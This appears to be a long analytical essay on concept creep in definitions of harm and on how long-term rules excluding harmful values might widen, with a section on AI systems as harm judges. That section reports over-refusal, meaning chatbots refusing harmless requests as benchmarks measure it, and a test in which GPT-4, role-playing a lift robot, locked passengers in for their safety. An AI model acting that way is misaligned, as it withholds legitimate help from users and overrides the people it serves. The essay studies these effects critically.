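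People used to see sexual advances at work as a private matter. In *Corne v. Bausch & Lomb* (1975), a federal judge in Arizona dismissed a claim by two women who had left their jobs because of a supervisor's advances. The judge warned that if the law against sex discrimination covered this, there could be a federal lawsuit every time one employee made a pass at another. In 1986 the US Supreme Court held that harassment could be discrimination if it was severe or pervasive enough to create an abusive workplace, and in 1998 it added that the law was not a general code of civility. The Arizona judge had identified a real risk, but requiring harassment to be severe or pervasive dealt with that risk better than refusing to recognise the harm at all.

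The concept kept widening, and some of the later disputes are harder to settle. In *Conceptual inflation, communication and understanding, and collective attention*, Kitsik (2025) describes how it was extended from the workplace to the street. Supporters argue that a single term shows that many small humiliations together keep women from taking an equal part in public life. Critics such as the journalist Joanna Williams want a narrower concept that separates "trivial irritations from criminal behaviours".

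Kitsik doubts that vocabulary limits people's understanding as much as both sides suppose. Spanish speakers use one word for fingers and toes without confusing them, and English speakers can describe an unwelcome advance in the street without calling it harassment. Kitsik thinks words like "harassment" matter mainly because they direct attention. They can arouse anger or fear, or bring a problem under an existing commitment. For example, a university that has promised to act on sexual harassment has to act on whatever people now call sexual harassment.

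This account fits part of Wood's story. She may have lacked a way to make sense of what had happened to her, as Fricker says, but she also needed officials to treat it as a good reason for leaving. The account also explains why the same process is more dangerous in an exclusion rule. If a society has promised to exclude harmful values, anyone who gets a practice classified as harmful triggers that promise, whether or not exclusion is a sensible response to the practice.

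### The case for widening

Haslam accepts part of the case for widening concepts of harm. Niemi and Young (2016) note that he credits growing sensitivity to harm with much moral progress and with declines in violence. But he worries that people who come to see themselves as victims may feel less able to change their situation.

The psychologist Mina Cikara disputed this in a reply to him, *Concept Expansion as a Source of Empowerment* (2016). She argues that calling subtle prejudice "prejudice" can help in several ways. Someone unsure whether a remark was hostile can stop wondering and compare experiences with others. That person may be angrier, but anger can lead to collective action. Well-meaning people learn what they did wrong, and bystanders learn when to object. Institutions that already deal with prejudice can then spend money on the newly recognised cases.

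Cikara supports this with research on related questions. In one study, members of a disadvantaged group who discussed what they had in common with an advantaged group became too optimistic about how fairly that group would share resources. In another, women became more willing to act together after reading openly hostile views about women, and less willing after reading patronising ones. Neither study tested the effects of widening a concept, so the argument is plausible but largely untested. Cikara does not deny that widening has drawbacks.

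In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell treat growing inclusion as a central kind of moral progress, as when people extend full moral standing to other races or begin to take the suffering of animals seriously. But they also count it as progress when people stop condemning conduct that was never wrong, so their view gives no general support for expanding the list of harms. They add that people tend to become less inclusive when outsiders seem threatening, which is a reason to worry about any public argument over whose values are too dangerous to tolerate.

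### What wider concepts cost

The best-supported drawback of wider concepts is that they can make harm seem less serious. *Broadened Concepts of Harm Appear Less Serious* (Dakin, McGrath and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which 1,819 Americans learned about workplace bullying, trauma or sexual harassment through mild examples, severe ones or a mixture. In every experiment, people who saw only mild examples thought the harm was less serious than people who saw severe ones did.

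That is unsurprising, since they had been shown milder examples. It would be more worrying if adding a few mild examples to severe ones had a disproportionate effect, but the researchers did not consistently find this. Cikara had argued that calling a pale shade "blue" doesn't make anyone less willing to call navy "blue". The experiments are consistent with that, because people can still agree that rape is sexual violence while feeling less urgency about sexual violence in general. If an exclusion rule against torturers came to cover parents who smack their children, the public might similarly become less willing to enforce it against torturers.

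Wider concepts of harm may also make people more vulnerable. Jones and McNally (2020), in *Does broadening one's concept of trauma undermine resilience?*, encouraged some participants to think of trauma broadly and others narrowly, then showed them a film clip of a mutilated corpse. Those with broader concepts had stronger negative emotions and were more likely to call the clip a personal trauma. Participants who called it a trauma reported more nightmares and other symptoms over the next few days. But encouraging broader concepts affected these reactions only indirectly, and anxious people may both hold broad concepts and react badly to corpses. Haslam and Tse (2024), in *Public awareness of mental illness*, cite the experiment as evidence that broad concepts lead to more symptoms, a stronger claim than the results justify.

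Diagnostic labels can also increase empathy for people while making their problems seem more lasting. In *Effects of diagnostic labels on perceptions of marginal cases of mental ill-health*, Altmann, Fleischer and colleagues (2024) asked 261 Americans about people with borderline symptoms. When a description began with a diagnosis, average empathy rose from 3.15 to 3.43 on a five-point scale, but the belief that the problems would last also rose, from 2.74 to 3.11. Both effects were clear only for bipolar disorder. A larger second experiment suggested that labels also make people seem less in control of their problems.

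Most of these harms fall on the people a wider concept is meant to help. Under an exclusion rule, the main harm would fall on the people accused, and laboratory studies of empathy and nightmares provide little evidence about that. Haslam came closer to describing it when he told the New Statesman (2022) that calling an interaction abusive "turns up the temperature" and adds to political polarisation.

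### Telling good widening from bad

Haslam and Tse distinguish recognising cases more accurately from merely lowering the threshold. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 groups do serious harm, and that a panel identifies 60 of them but wrongly condemns 20 harmless groups. If the panel lowers its threshold, it might identify 90 harmful groups but wrongly condemn 200 harmless ones. If it instead gets better at recognising harm, it might identify 90 and still wrongly condemn only 20.

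Doctors first came to recognise battered children mostly by identifying the causes of injuries more accurately. In 1962 the American paediatrician C. Henry Kempe and his colleagues described how doctors could tell from X-rays and other signs that injuries which parents called accidents were the result of beatings. Doctors already knew that a broken arm was harmful, so once they knew how it had happened, they could recognise the abuse without a broader idea of injury.

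Accuracy is harder to judge when people disagree about what counts as harm. Drafters could then put three questions to any proposed extension:

1. Does the conduct set back the same interest as the core cases do?
2. Can supporters identify a victim?
3. Would the claim still stand if nobody disapproved of the conduct?

Marital rape passes because it takes away a woman's control over her own body, as other rape does, and she would object to it regardless of how society regarded her husband. The table applies the same questions to some other claims.

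| Claim | Same interest? | Victim? | Independent of disapproval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling a partner through threats and isolation is abuse | Yes, safety and freedom at home | The partner | Yes |
| Beating an animal for fun is cruelty | Yes, freedom from pain | The animal | Yes |
| Private sex between consenting men harms society | No | None that opponents could show | No |
| Blasphemy harms believers | No, they remain free to worship | Believers who are distressed | No |

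England and Wales made coercive control a crime in 2015. The offence extended the law beyond physical violence but kept a demanding threshold, because prosecutors have to show repeated or continuous behaviour with a serious effect on the victim.

The questions would not have settled every argument at the time. Hale would have replied that a wife had already consented, so her husband took nothing from her. Opponents of homosexuality said that it corrupted the young, and they could have named young men as its victims. To test these claims, a panel would have to ask wives whether they had consented and demand evidence of corruption, but people who are confident of the answer rarely do either. The second question also works only if people agree about who can be a victim. It doesn't help with abortion, where the two sides disagree about whether a fetus has the moral standing of a child.

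The test also has an unfair advantage because anyone who writes it now already knows which historical cases it has to get right. Its first question could also rule out a real injury to an interest that nobody had yet thought to protect. That risk is acceptable in a rule that takes away a group's share of the future, but an injury failing that question is a poor reason to leave its victims without any protection.

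### Protecting more people without excluding more

When the law recognised marital rape, it protected wives and exposed husbands who raped them to punishment. It did nothing to people who had merely defended the husbands' immunity. The committee members who voted in 1984 to keep most of that immunity could go on voting, publishing and arguing that they had been right.

Suppose Britain had instead had a rule excluding anyone whose values condoned rape. In 1991 the new definition would have turned those committee members, and everyone else who still accepted the old law, into people who condoned rape, without any change in their conduct or opinions. The ruling would have been just as good for wives, but the rule would have excluded many people who might have changed their minds within a few years.

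In practice, protecting more people often means punishing more people. *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* describes a study of 201 Americans by Chan and Haslam (2019), *Broad concepts of sexism predict polarized moral judgments of victims and perpetrators*. People with broader concepts of sexism favoured harsher punishment for the men in a workplace case, and also tended to think that the woman had suffered more harm and deserved compensation. The study can't show that the broad concepts caused these judgements, but it suggests that the same people will tend to want both more protection and more punishment.

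A society can end even a grave harm without casting out the people who defended it. When the British Parliament banned bull-baiting in 1835, people who enjoyed it lost a pastime but kept their other rights. When Parliament voted in 1833 to abolish slavery in most of the empire, it gave the owners £20 million in compensation and the people they had enslaved nothing. That was a shameful bargain, but ending slavery required only that the owners lose their power over other people. Taking anything else from them would not have made those people any freer.

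So a society can usually recognise a new harm without denying standing to people who defend the harmful conduct, if it can stop the conduct or help the victims leave without excluding those people. Some people will have to lose a particular power, as an abusive parent loses custody. Excluding them more widely becomes easier to justify only if they keep using their remaining power to inflict the harm and no narrower measure works.

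The drafters of a long-term rule could keep two lists. The first would name the injuries from which everyone is protected, and later generations could add to it as they learned more. The second would name the few acts for which a group could lose its whole share, and it would be much harder to extend. If people later discovered that a common practice caused terrible suffering, they could forbid it without also having to banish everyone who had practised or defended it.

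This would not work equally well for every group. A sect whose whole way of life depended on the newly forbidden practice might see little difference between a ban and exclusion. Enforcement could also be difficult in a distant galaxy, where stopping the practice might require taking control of the place. But even then, the group's members would still have a say.

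## Would AI systems applying harm criteria widen them, freeze them or hold them steady?

AI systems could widen harm criteria, freeze them or hold them steady, depending mostly on how people use the systems and who can change them. A system that judges each case separately, under the same instructions and with no further training, should keep its standard steadier than a human panel would. But it would also keep any mistakes in the standard it had learned, and a new version could change its verdicts everywhere at once.

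### Does the human effect appear in machines?

People tend to count more borderline cases as harmful when clear ones become rare, at least if nobody tells them whether they are right. Albrecht and Spektor looked for the same effect in a small neural network that learned to sort numbers between 0 and 1 into two categories, split at 0.5. Halfway through training, numbers above 0.5 became rare. In a later test with a similar imbalance, the network correctly classified only 61% of the 161 items in the rare category, but practically all of the 838 in the common one.

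So the network narrowed the rare category. Its training rewarded accuracy, and when one category is rare, a doubtful item usually belongs to the common one. People who get feedback shift in the same direction.

This is weak evidence about how large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, would behave. The network had a single hidden unit and processed five numbers at a time. Larger versions behaved similarly, but Albrecht and Spektor accept that more complex designs might not. A language model has billions of adjustable parameters and learns from human writing, which contains many judgements made by comparison. If it judges many cases in one conversation, it also processes its earlier verdicts when it judges the next case.

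Those earlier verdicts do affect later ones. Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, gave three language models the same 30 research proposals in 200 random orders and had them accept or reject each proposal in turn. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals that came straight after a rejection, but only 66.6% of those that came straight after an acceptance. Some of that 6.4-point gap, at most about 3.4 points, arises because each proposal appeared only once in each order, so an acceptance left slightly fewer good proposals to come. When Li and Ding allowed for the quality of each proposal, an acceptance still made all three models less likely to accept the next proposal.

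If a model screened value systems in this way, a run of harmless ones might make it slightly more likely to exclude the next. The effect probably wouldn't keep growing, since only the previous verdict mattered for Gemini and only the last three for Claude Haiku 4.5. Li and Ding varied the order of the proposals, not how common bad ones were, so their study didn't directly test the effect of prevalence.

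An older experiment comes closer in one respect. In *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) had four models score passages from 0 to 3 for how well they answered a search query. Passages that deserved a 2 generally scored higher after a run of useless passages than after a run of excellent ones, so the models rated middling cases higher when clear ones were missing. One model showed the reverse in one arrangement, but that result was barely significant (*p* = 0.049). All four models are now well out of date.

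Starting a fresh conversation for each case is a simple way to stop earlier cases from affecting a model's verdicts. Temkit (2026) recommends this in *AMEL*, which tested twelve models on tasks that included moderating forum comments. Putting earlier cases in the conversation changed a model's usual verdict in 15.3% of comparisons overall and 10.9% of those about comments. Verdicts shifted about twice as much on items that a model answered inconsistently when it saw them alone. Unlike a human panel, a model can judge each case without remembering the previous ones. If it receives only the rule and one case, it has no information about how common clear cases have become, so their rarity can't move its threshold.

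The way a case is described can still sway a model's judgement. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that added context typically made models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to choose an action that broke a moral rule. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) reports that models ranked moral priorities in much the same order across languages, with an average correlation of 0.88, but that the strength of their judgements shifted. A model applying a fixed threshold of harm could therefore exclude a group in one language but tolerate it in another.

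### Refusing harmless requests

Chatbots trained to refuse dangerous requests also refuse some harmless ones that sound similar, such as a programmer's question about how to kill a process. How often this happens depends heavily on the test. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that recent models refused only 0.4 to 2.8% of the prompts in XSTest, an established set of harmless requests, but 15.2 to 45.2% of those in FalseReject, a newer and harder set.

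Models also differ greatly in how often they refuse. *RefusalBench* (2026) gave the same biology prompts to a range of models, and their refusal rates ran from 0.6% to 94.9%. Three models refused more than half of the prompts that the researchers wrote as legitimate research requests. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of these but 51.9% of the borderline ones, which is hard to explain as caution about risk.

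Developers have a reason to err in this direction. If a chatbot helps someone make a weapon, the company may face a scandal, but a biologist who gets an unhelpful answer will probably try another chatbot. A company that ran an exclusion panel might face similar pressure.

Still, these figures measure how broadly models refuse at one point in time, and don't show that their standards are widening. The low rates on XSTest suggest that developers can reduce needless refusals once someone measures them, although models may only have become good at that kind of question. A refusal also doesn't always mean that the request was judged harmful, because a developer may want its model to refuse doubtful requests even if the developer thinks they are probably harmless.

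A model could also learn a broad concept from the people who label its training examples. If most of them counted a single unkind act as bullying, the model would learn to do the same and apply their standard to everyone. Later updates might widen the concept further. *DriftGuard* (2026) describes a filter for toxic comments that its designers retrain when online language changes. In one version, each update uses 800 examples, including 480 toxic comments that the filter is at risk of missing and 200 harmless ones that it is at risk of flagging. That mix may be sensible if people keep inventing new insults, but many such updates could also make the filter broader, so the designers would need to keep checking how many harmless comments it flags.

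### Can a written rule hold a model still?

A model can widen a rule without any change to the rule's wording. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 played a robot that operates a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The first law forbids a robot to injure people or, through inaction, allow them to come to harm. After passengers mentioned a deadly virus and a lockdown, a couple got in and insisted on going to the lobby. GPT-4 locked them in the lift for their own safety. It later released them on the grounds that keeping them there might do more harm.

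For a larger test, He and colleagues took 56 principles from the constitution, a list of principles for training its model Claude, that Anthropic published in 2023. Five other models judged whether chatbot responses complied with each principle. For 20 of the principles, at least one model disagreed with the rest in more than half of the conversations. For two of those, on equality and on desiring only humanity's benefit, the share was more than 85%.

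A study by He and colleagues looked at conversations where a model reached opposite verdicts when told to read a principle narrowly or broadly. Without either instruction, all five models usually gave the broad verdict. This is less worrying for an exclusion rule because one of the exceptions was a principle about avoiding toxicity, racism, sexism "and other forms of harm", which most of the models read narrowly. A broad reading can also be more lenient. If a principle says that every response must encourage liberty, a soup recipe fails on a literal reading but passes on one that considers the principle's purpose.

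To measure disagreement, He and colleagues used Shannon entropy:

*D* = −Σ *p*(*y*) log₂ *p*(*y*)

Here *p*(*y*) is the share of judges who reach verdict *y*. With two possible verdicts, *D* is 0 when all judges agree and 1 when they split evenly. If four of five models classify a response as compliant, *D* is −(0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2), or about 0.72.

The researchers then gave the models twelve instructions adapted from the rules that courts use to interpret statutes, including one to read narrowly and one to read broadly. On the five principles that had caused the most disagreement, the models disagreed most, or nearly so, when they had no such instruction. Many of the instructions reduced disagreement about a principle against making assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for the principle about humanity's benefit. Judges often leave lenity, the rule that resolves doubt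 in the defendant's favor, until last, but a developer can put a rule for doubtful cases in every prompt.

Rewriting the principles worked very well. In a separate experiment, one model judged each principle under all twelve instructions while another proposed clearer wording. The table paraphrases the results.

| Original principle | Disagreement | Revised principle | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
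| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | 0.265 | Do not promote or condone them | 0.027 |
| Respect people's privacy, family and property | 0.345 | Do not infringe them | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought and religion | 0.317 | Include nothing that violates it | 0.051 |
| Minimise threats to humanity | 0.413 | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks | 0.033 |
| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | 0.337 | Prioritise actions that reduce them | 0.016 |

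Although most of the seven people who compared the versions saw no substantial change in meaning, the first three revisions narrow a duty to do good into a ban on doing wrong. A soup recipe, for example, doesn't oppose torture, but it doesn't condone it either. The difference would matter a great deal in an exclusion rule, because a rule against groups that fail to oppose cruelty could exclude a silent monastery that practises none.

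He and colleagues warn that verdicts can be consistent without matching what the rule's author intended. The judges they used were fairly small models, and newer ones may agree more or less often.

### When people widen the criteria themselves

Even if a model's interpretation of harm never drifted, it would apply a wider rule if someone gave it one. Fearnley and Habli (2025) argue in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* that people who work on AI have already broadened one of their own central terms, "safe". The paper starts from safety engineering, where a safe system poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment, and where harm to health mostly meant death, injury and severe psychological damage.

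They argue that "safety" has since crept in both of Haslam's directions. Horizontally, it now covers unfair hiring algorithms, damage to democracy and the possible loss of human control over AI. Britain's AI Safety Institute, for example, listed biased outputs and influence on democracy among the properties relevant to safety. Vertically, it now includes milder effects on mood and emotional wellbeing, such as a chatbot making its users anxious or dependent.

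The case for vertical creep is fairly convincing. The case for horizontal creep is weaker, because Fearnley and Habli compare engineers who built trains and power stations with a different group, people who study AI. Human extinction also fits the old definition easily, since that definition covers harm to human health and extinction would kill everyone. They reply that worries about existential risk extend to the loss of human agency, which is a fair point about some of those worries but not about extinction.

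Fearnley and Habli attribute much of the change in the meaning of "safety" to the technology. A nuclear reactor can't discriminate against job applicants, so its engineers had no need for a concept of safety that covered discrimination. To that extent, people widened the term because they had found new harms. Fearnley and Habli take no position on whether the change is progress overall, but they see benefits, such as assessments that consider a system's effects on society as well as its technical faults. Critics complain that the term now covers too much. The philosopher John Tasioulas said that the declaration from a 2023 international summit on AI safety had stretched safety to include "pretty much all values under the sun".

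If drafters told a panel of AI systems to exclude "unsafe" value systems, the verdicts would depend on which decade's meaning of "unsafe" those AI systems had learned. The UK's AI Safety Institute is now called the AI Security Institute, so the broad use of "safety" may not last.

### Learning from one period, and from one another

A model learns from what people had written by a certain date. If someone had trained one entirely on English texts from before 1980, it would probably have treated rape within marriage as less serious than other rape, as many respectable lawyers did. Without further training, it would continue to do so after public opinion had changed. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) argues that models used to judge safety are already too rigid and keep to their prior verdicts when the context should change them.

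Retraining on newer text would help only if people had kept forming their own opinions, and models now produce part of what people publish. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites an estimate that at least 13.5% of the biomedical abstracts in PubMed in 2024 were processed by a language model. Words that ChatGPT overuses, such as "delve", have also become more common in podcasts. This influence might narrow the range of ideas that later models learn, especially since *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (2024) reports that training models to be helpful and harmless reduces their conceptual diversity. But people can pick up a word without changing their opinions, and *When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic* (2026) warns against inferring uniform thought from changes in language.

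Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, set out how a feedback loop could narrow opinion itself. In their mathematical model, each of *N* − 1 people makes noisy observations of some quantity and also consults one AI system. The system learns from everyone's opinions and reports back a combined view. Each person takes this as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they told the system earlier, so they count their own opinion twice. The system then learns from their increased confidence. If λ₁ is how far the system trusts each person and λ₂ is how far each person trusts the system, the group is certain to settle on a false answer whenever

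(*N* − 1) λ₁ λ₂ > 1.

With 100 people and trust of 0.1 in each direction, the left side is exactly 1. If both kinds of trust rise to 0.2, the left side is 4, and more observations no longer correct the group's beliefs. The result assumes that people never discover the double counting. It also concerns questions with a true answer, so it applies more directly to whether a practice injures children than to whether the practice is wicked.

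Qiu and colleagues also used a small language model to simulate 100 people and an authority they repeatedly consulted about four controversial topics. On each topic, opinions converged near one end of the scale. The simulated people received no new outside evidence, which makes convergence much easier.

The real data are more mixed. The researchers analysed about 838,000 chatbot conversations from a single year and measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages. Variety fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5. However, variety turned downwards after each of the three model updates they could study. They call this evidence preliminary and do not know what caused the drops. Someone who raises fewer topics with a chatbot may still hold as many opinions as before.

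If such a loop did take hold, it could freeze the rule after it had widened, instead of preserving the narrow rule that the drafters wrote. For example, people might believe a model that overstated the harm done by a strict religious sect, and then write the texts from which the next model learned.

### Errors that nobody disputes

Human judges make different mistakes, and when they disagree, people have a reason to look again. Suppose three judges each wrongly condemn 10% of harmless groups, and their errors are independent. Out of 1,000 harmless groups, all three would condemn only about one (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 1,000). They would disagree about 270 others, which someone could review.

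Suppose the judges were replaced by three copies of one model that has the same error rate and always gives the same answer to the same case. The copies would unanimously condemn 100 harmless groups, and adding more copies would not reduce that number. Anyone who took unanimity as a sign of reliability would trust these verdicts more than those of the human judges, although each copy is only as accurate as each human judge.

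Drafters could use several different models instead. The five that He and colleagues tested disagreed often enough to expose many doubtful cases, though models trained on similar text may share some errors. Legal instructions made the five more consistent. Some of the disagreement that such instructions remove is noise, but some may be the only sign that a rule is unclear or that one model has applied it better than the others. A panel could first run its models without the instructions and send every disputed case to people.

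### Who can change the model?

At present, the company that develops an AI system mostly decides which principles it follows. According to He et al., developers chose the principles for the first AI constitutions themselves. Anthropic later ran an experiment in which about 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on principles. They submitted more than 1,100 statements, some of which contradicted each other, and the developers filtered them and reworded the ones they used. He et al. point out that this process had nothing comparable to the elections, judicial review and public records that constrain lawmakers.

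Whoever controls the model that applies an exclusion rule could widen the rule by rewriting its text, which outsiders might notice. They could also widen it without changing the published text, by retraining the model or lowering the score at which it counts a group as harmful. A model update could even widen the rule by accident. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), which examines how models grade essays, warns that a change of model version can look like a change in the students' work. Similarly, if a new version excluded more groups, people might conclude that the world had become more harmful.

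Software makes this kind of change easier to detect than a change in a human panel. A developer can keep the original model and run it on the same cases as its replacement, whereas nobody can ask the judges of fifty years ago to decide today's cases. Testers should hide the old verdicts from the new model, since *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports that earlier scores compromise a model's independence. The drafters could require whoever updates the model to publish every case on which the two versions disagree, and could give someone else the power to approve the update. Groups that the old version tolerated but the new one would exclude could then object before the update took effect.

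## Would a narrow rule against harmful values grow to cover disliked ones?

A narrow rule against harmful values would probably grow to cover some disliked ones if people kept reviewing it for long enough and found additions easier to make than removals. Neither condition is inevitable, and some of the growth would be moral learning. The argument for expecting growth runs as follows:

1. No drafter can define "harmful" so exactly that there are no borderline cases.
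2. Over time, people will propose reading or rewriting the rule to cover some of these cases.
3. Some proposals will succeed, and later generations will find it harder to undo them than it was to adopt them.
4. Because people tend to see harm in what they condemn, some successful proposals will reach values whose followers harm nobody by the drafters' standard.
5. So the longer the rule lasts, the more likely it is to exclude values that people merely dislike.

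The claim that additions are hard to undo is the weakest step in the argument. It fits American sex-offender registers well, but the diagnostic criteria in the American psychiatric manual did not loosen on average, and Russia's parliament softened its law on inciting hatred in 2018.

### When is a slippery-slope argument sound?

People who object that a narrow rule would grow to cover disliked values are making a slippery-slope argument. They oppose a rule that may be acceptable in itself because they think it makes a worse one more likely. In *Slippery Slopes* (1985), the legal scholar Frederick Schauer called the acceptable decision the "instant case" and the feared one the "danger case". Mayo's *The Role Of Slippery Slope Arguments In Public Policy Debates* explains that Schauer separated such arguments from complaints that a rule is already too broad. If the word "harmful" covers a peaceful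 sect when the rule is adopted, the rule is too broad from the start, and the remedy is better wording.

A slippery-slope argument also needs evidence that the slide is likely. The blog The Incidental Economist gives the example of the US government's power to tax, which in theory would allow it to take 100% of everyone's income. This power doesn't create a slippery slope, because no government has an incentive to wreck its own economy. Schauer thought people often exaggerate slippery-slope arguments, and *Living on a Slippery Slope* says they sound convincing even when the details are vague or missing.

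Mayo considers such an argument legitimate when the first step significantly raises the risk of the danger case, and the danger is bad enough to outweigh the first step's benefits. For example, if a wide exclusion rule would do ten times as much damage as a narrow one would prevent, drafters should reject the narrow rule if it raises the chance of the wide one by more than ten percentage points.

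Rizzo and Whitman, in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, list three objections to slippery slope arguments in general. The first is that people could refuse the bad step when they come to it. But the people who come to it may not be the ones who took the first step, and even the same people may have weaker moments. Schauer compared such people to smokers trying to quit who keep no cigarettes in the house.

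The second objection is that if the first step leads to disaster, it should not look attractive. That is true for anyone who can see the whole chain of events, but the argument is meant to show that chain to people who can't.

The third objection is much harder to answer when the rule is about values. Later generations who widen the rule will presumably think they have good reasons, and the argument assumes that today's drafters know better. Drafters in 1800 would have regarded recognizing rape within marriage as a slide. So predicting that a rule will grow is not enough, and each extension needs to be assessed separately.

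### How one exclusion could lead to another

*The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, by the legal scholar Eugene Volokh (2003), describes several ways in which one decision can make another more likely, even if anyone can tell the two apart. The one that best fits an exclusion rule works through political power. In Volokh's example, half of the public owns guns, most owners oppose a handgun ban, and total opposition is 52.5%. The state then makes guns harder to buy, and over the years the owners' share of the public falls to 40%. Opposition to a ban drops to 47%, even though nobody has changed their mind.

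Exclusion could do this much faster, because it can remove opponents from the electorate in a single step. Suppose 100 delegates would reject a proposal to exclude very strict religious communities by 54 votes to 46. If an earlier decision had removed 12 delegates, 11 of whom would have voted no, the proposal would pass 45 to 43.

The wish to treat similar cases alike can have the same effect. Volokh imagines voters choosing whether the state should help parents pay for private schools. Only half would vote to go directly from no help to help with every private school, which is not enough to pass. But 60% would support help with secular schools alone. Once that exists, 60% would vote to add religious schools, because some of those who wanted no help at all dislike discrimination against religious schools even more. Similarly, panel members who had opposed any exclusion rule might still vote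 to extend a rule against torturing people to cover torturing animals, because they would find the narrower rule arbitrary.

A first exclusion can also make later ones easier. Volokh's example is a gun register, which tells the police whose homes to search if the state later bans guns. Similarly, a panel that had collected records on every group's beliefs would find its second target more easily than its first.

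People's attitudes may change too. Many reasonably treat a law's existence as evidence that it is sound. Volokh expects this most when the question seems complicated and people trust the institution that decided it. Both conditions would probably hold if a panel with superintelligent advisers made the decision.

People also forget the reasons for a decision. In 1979 the US Supreme Court let the police record dialled phone numbers without a warrant, partly because callers knew that telephone companies kept such records. According to Volokh, that reason was no longer part of the argument by the time Congress debated tracking people's internet use in 2001. People might similarly come to remember a decision to exclude a sect for torturing prisoners as a decision against the sect's religion.

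Finally, most people don't pay much attention to small changes, and few would campaign for an obscure group whose only claim was to a galaxy they would never visit.

Volokh describes these mechanisms but does not measure them. He wanted to include case studies but found it very hard to tell whether one legal change had caused the next. He adds that a first step can backfire by energising its opponents, and that slippery slopes are unlikely among voters who are well informed and have stable, consistent preferences. Good AI advisers might bring people closer to that ideal, but they would do less about the loss of votes, which can change the result even if every voter is perfectly rational.

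### A rule against suffering, read four ways

Suppose a rule excludes "values whose fulfilment requires the suffering of beings who do not consent," and its first readers understand this to mean the values of people who aim to torture others. Later readers could interpret each term more broadly, one at a time, while the rule's wording stayed the same.

| Term | First reading | Later reading | Whom the rule then excludes |
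|---|---|---|---|
| "beings" | Humans | Any animal that can feel pain | People whose traditions require meat |
| "suffering" | Torture | Any serious hardship | People who believe that criminals deserve to suffer in prison |
| "do not consent" | Parents may consent for their children | Only the child's own consent counts | Parents who give their children a strict religious upbringing |
| "requires" | Aims at | Knowingly allows | People who want to preserve wild nature |

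Readers who begin to count harm to animals have probably learned something. A pig in a cramped cage suffers whatever anyone thinks of farming, and its interest in avoiding pain is the same kind that the rule protects in humans. But that doesn't mean people who eat meat should lose their share of the future. Most of them would be just as happy with meat that hurt no animal, so their values don't require suffering. For the rest, a ban on painful farming would protect the animals without excluding anyone.

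Retributive punishment is a harder case than eating meat. A person who thinks that murderers deserve to suffer wants suffering partly for its own sake, and in that respect is closer to a sadist than the meat-eater is. Supporters of retribution reply that a murderer has lost the right to object. Philosophers have argued about this for centuries without settling it, so a panel that extended the rule to retribution would be taking sides in an open dispute. But the panel could not safely exempt everyone who claims that suffering is deserved, because the fanatics in Cederborg's example also believe that heretics deserve their torment. It would be best to draw the line by the severity of the treatment, which would forbid torture for any reason but not ordinary prison sentences.

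A limit based on severity can still expand, however. Rizzo and Whitman describe how a US appeals court struck down an ordinance that Skokie, Illinois, had used to try to stop a Nazi demonstration. The court feared that if "psychic trauma" justified silencing speakers, anger, unrest and eventually mere dispute might justify it too.

Widening the rule to cover strict religious upbringing would mostly be a mistake. Long fasts and fear of hell can make children miserable, and children don't meaningfully consent to them, but they don't consent to vaccinations or homework either. A panel that consistently counted hardship without consent as harm would have to exclude nearly all parents, so in practice it would single out those whose religion it disliked. Some strict parents beat their children, which is abuse in any home, and the remedy is to take away the parent's power over the child.

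Wild nature is the most uncertain case. Hunger, parasites and predators cause enormous pain, and anyone who counts the suffering of farm animals will struggle to explain why a deer's suffering matters less. Later generations may think today's indifference was a terrible mistake. Still, someone who leaves a forest alone is not hurting the deer, and nobody yet knows how to prevent most of this suffering without destroying the forest. The case against stocking lifeless planets with predators and prey is stronger, because that would create new victims. Limiting that one practice would be enough, and conservationists could keep their share.

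After all four changes, the rule would cover most people. It could hardly be enforced against all of them, since the majority would have to vote to exclude itself. Selective enforcement is more likely, because a rule this broad would let a panel choose its targets, as Russian courts did with the law against extremism.

### A simple ratchet

A small model shows how much depends on removals. Suppose that at each review there is a 5% chance that the panel adds one new kind of value to the rule, and that it never removes any. The chance of at least one addition in 50 reviews is

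1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92, or 92%.

If the reviews took place every ten years, that would be five centuries, a very short time for a rule meant to govern galaxies.

Now suppose that additions can be reversed. Let *a* be the chance of a new addition at each review and *r* the chance that the panel removes any given earlier one. After *t* reviews, the average number of additions in force is

(*a* / *r*) × (1 − (1 − *r*)ᵗ).

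As *t* grows, this approaches *a* / *r*. The table keeps *a* at 5%.

| Chance of removing each addition at each review | Average in force after 50 reviews | Chance that at least one is in force after 50 reviews | Long-run average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.5 | 92% | Grows without limit |
| 1% | 2.0 | 87% | 5 |
| 5% | 0.9 | 61% | 1 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 40% | 0.5 |

Even a small chance of removal stops the list from growing for ever. Its length in the long run depends on how likely removals are compared with additions, so a panel that rarely does either can end up with as long a list as one that often does both.

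A mistaken addition with a 5% chance of removal at each review lasts 20 reviews on average. But if the rule is frozen while the addition is in force, the addition lasts as long as the freeze. The chance that a freeze would preserve at least one such addition is about 34% after ten reviews and 61% after 50. Freezing the rule early is therefore less likely to preserve a wrongful exclusion, but it leaves less time to discover harms that the drafters overlooked.

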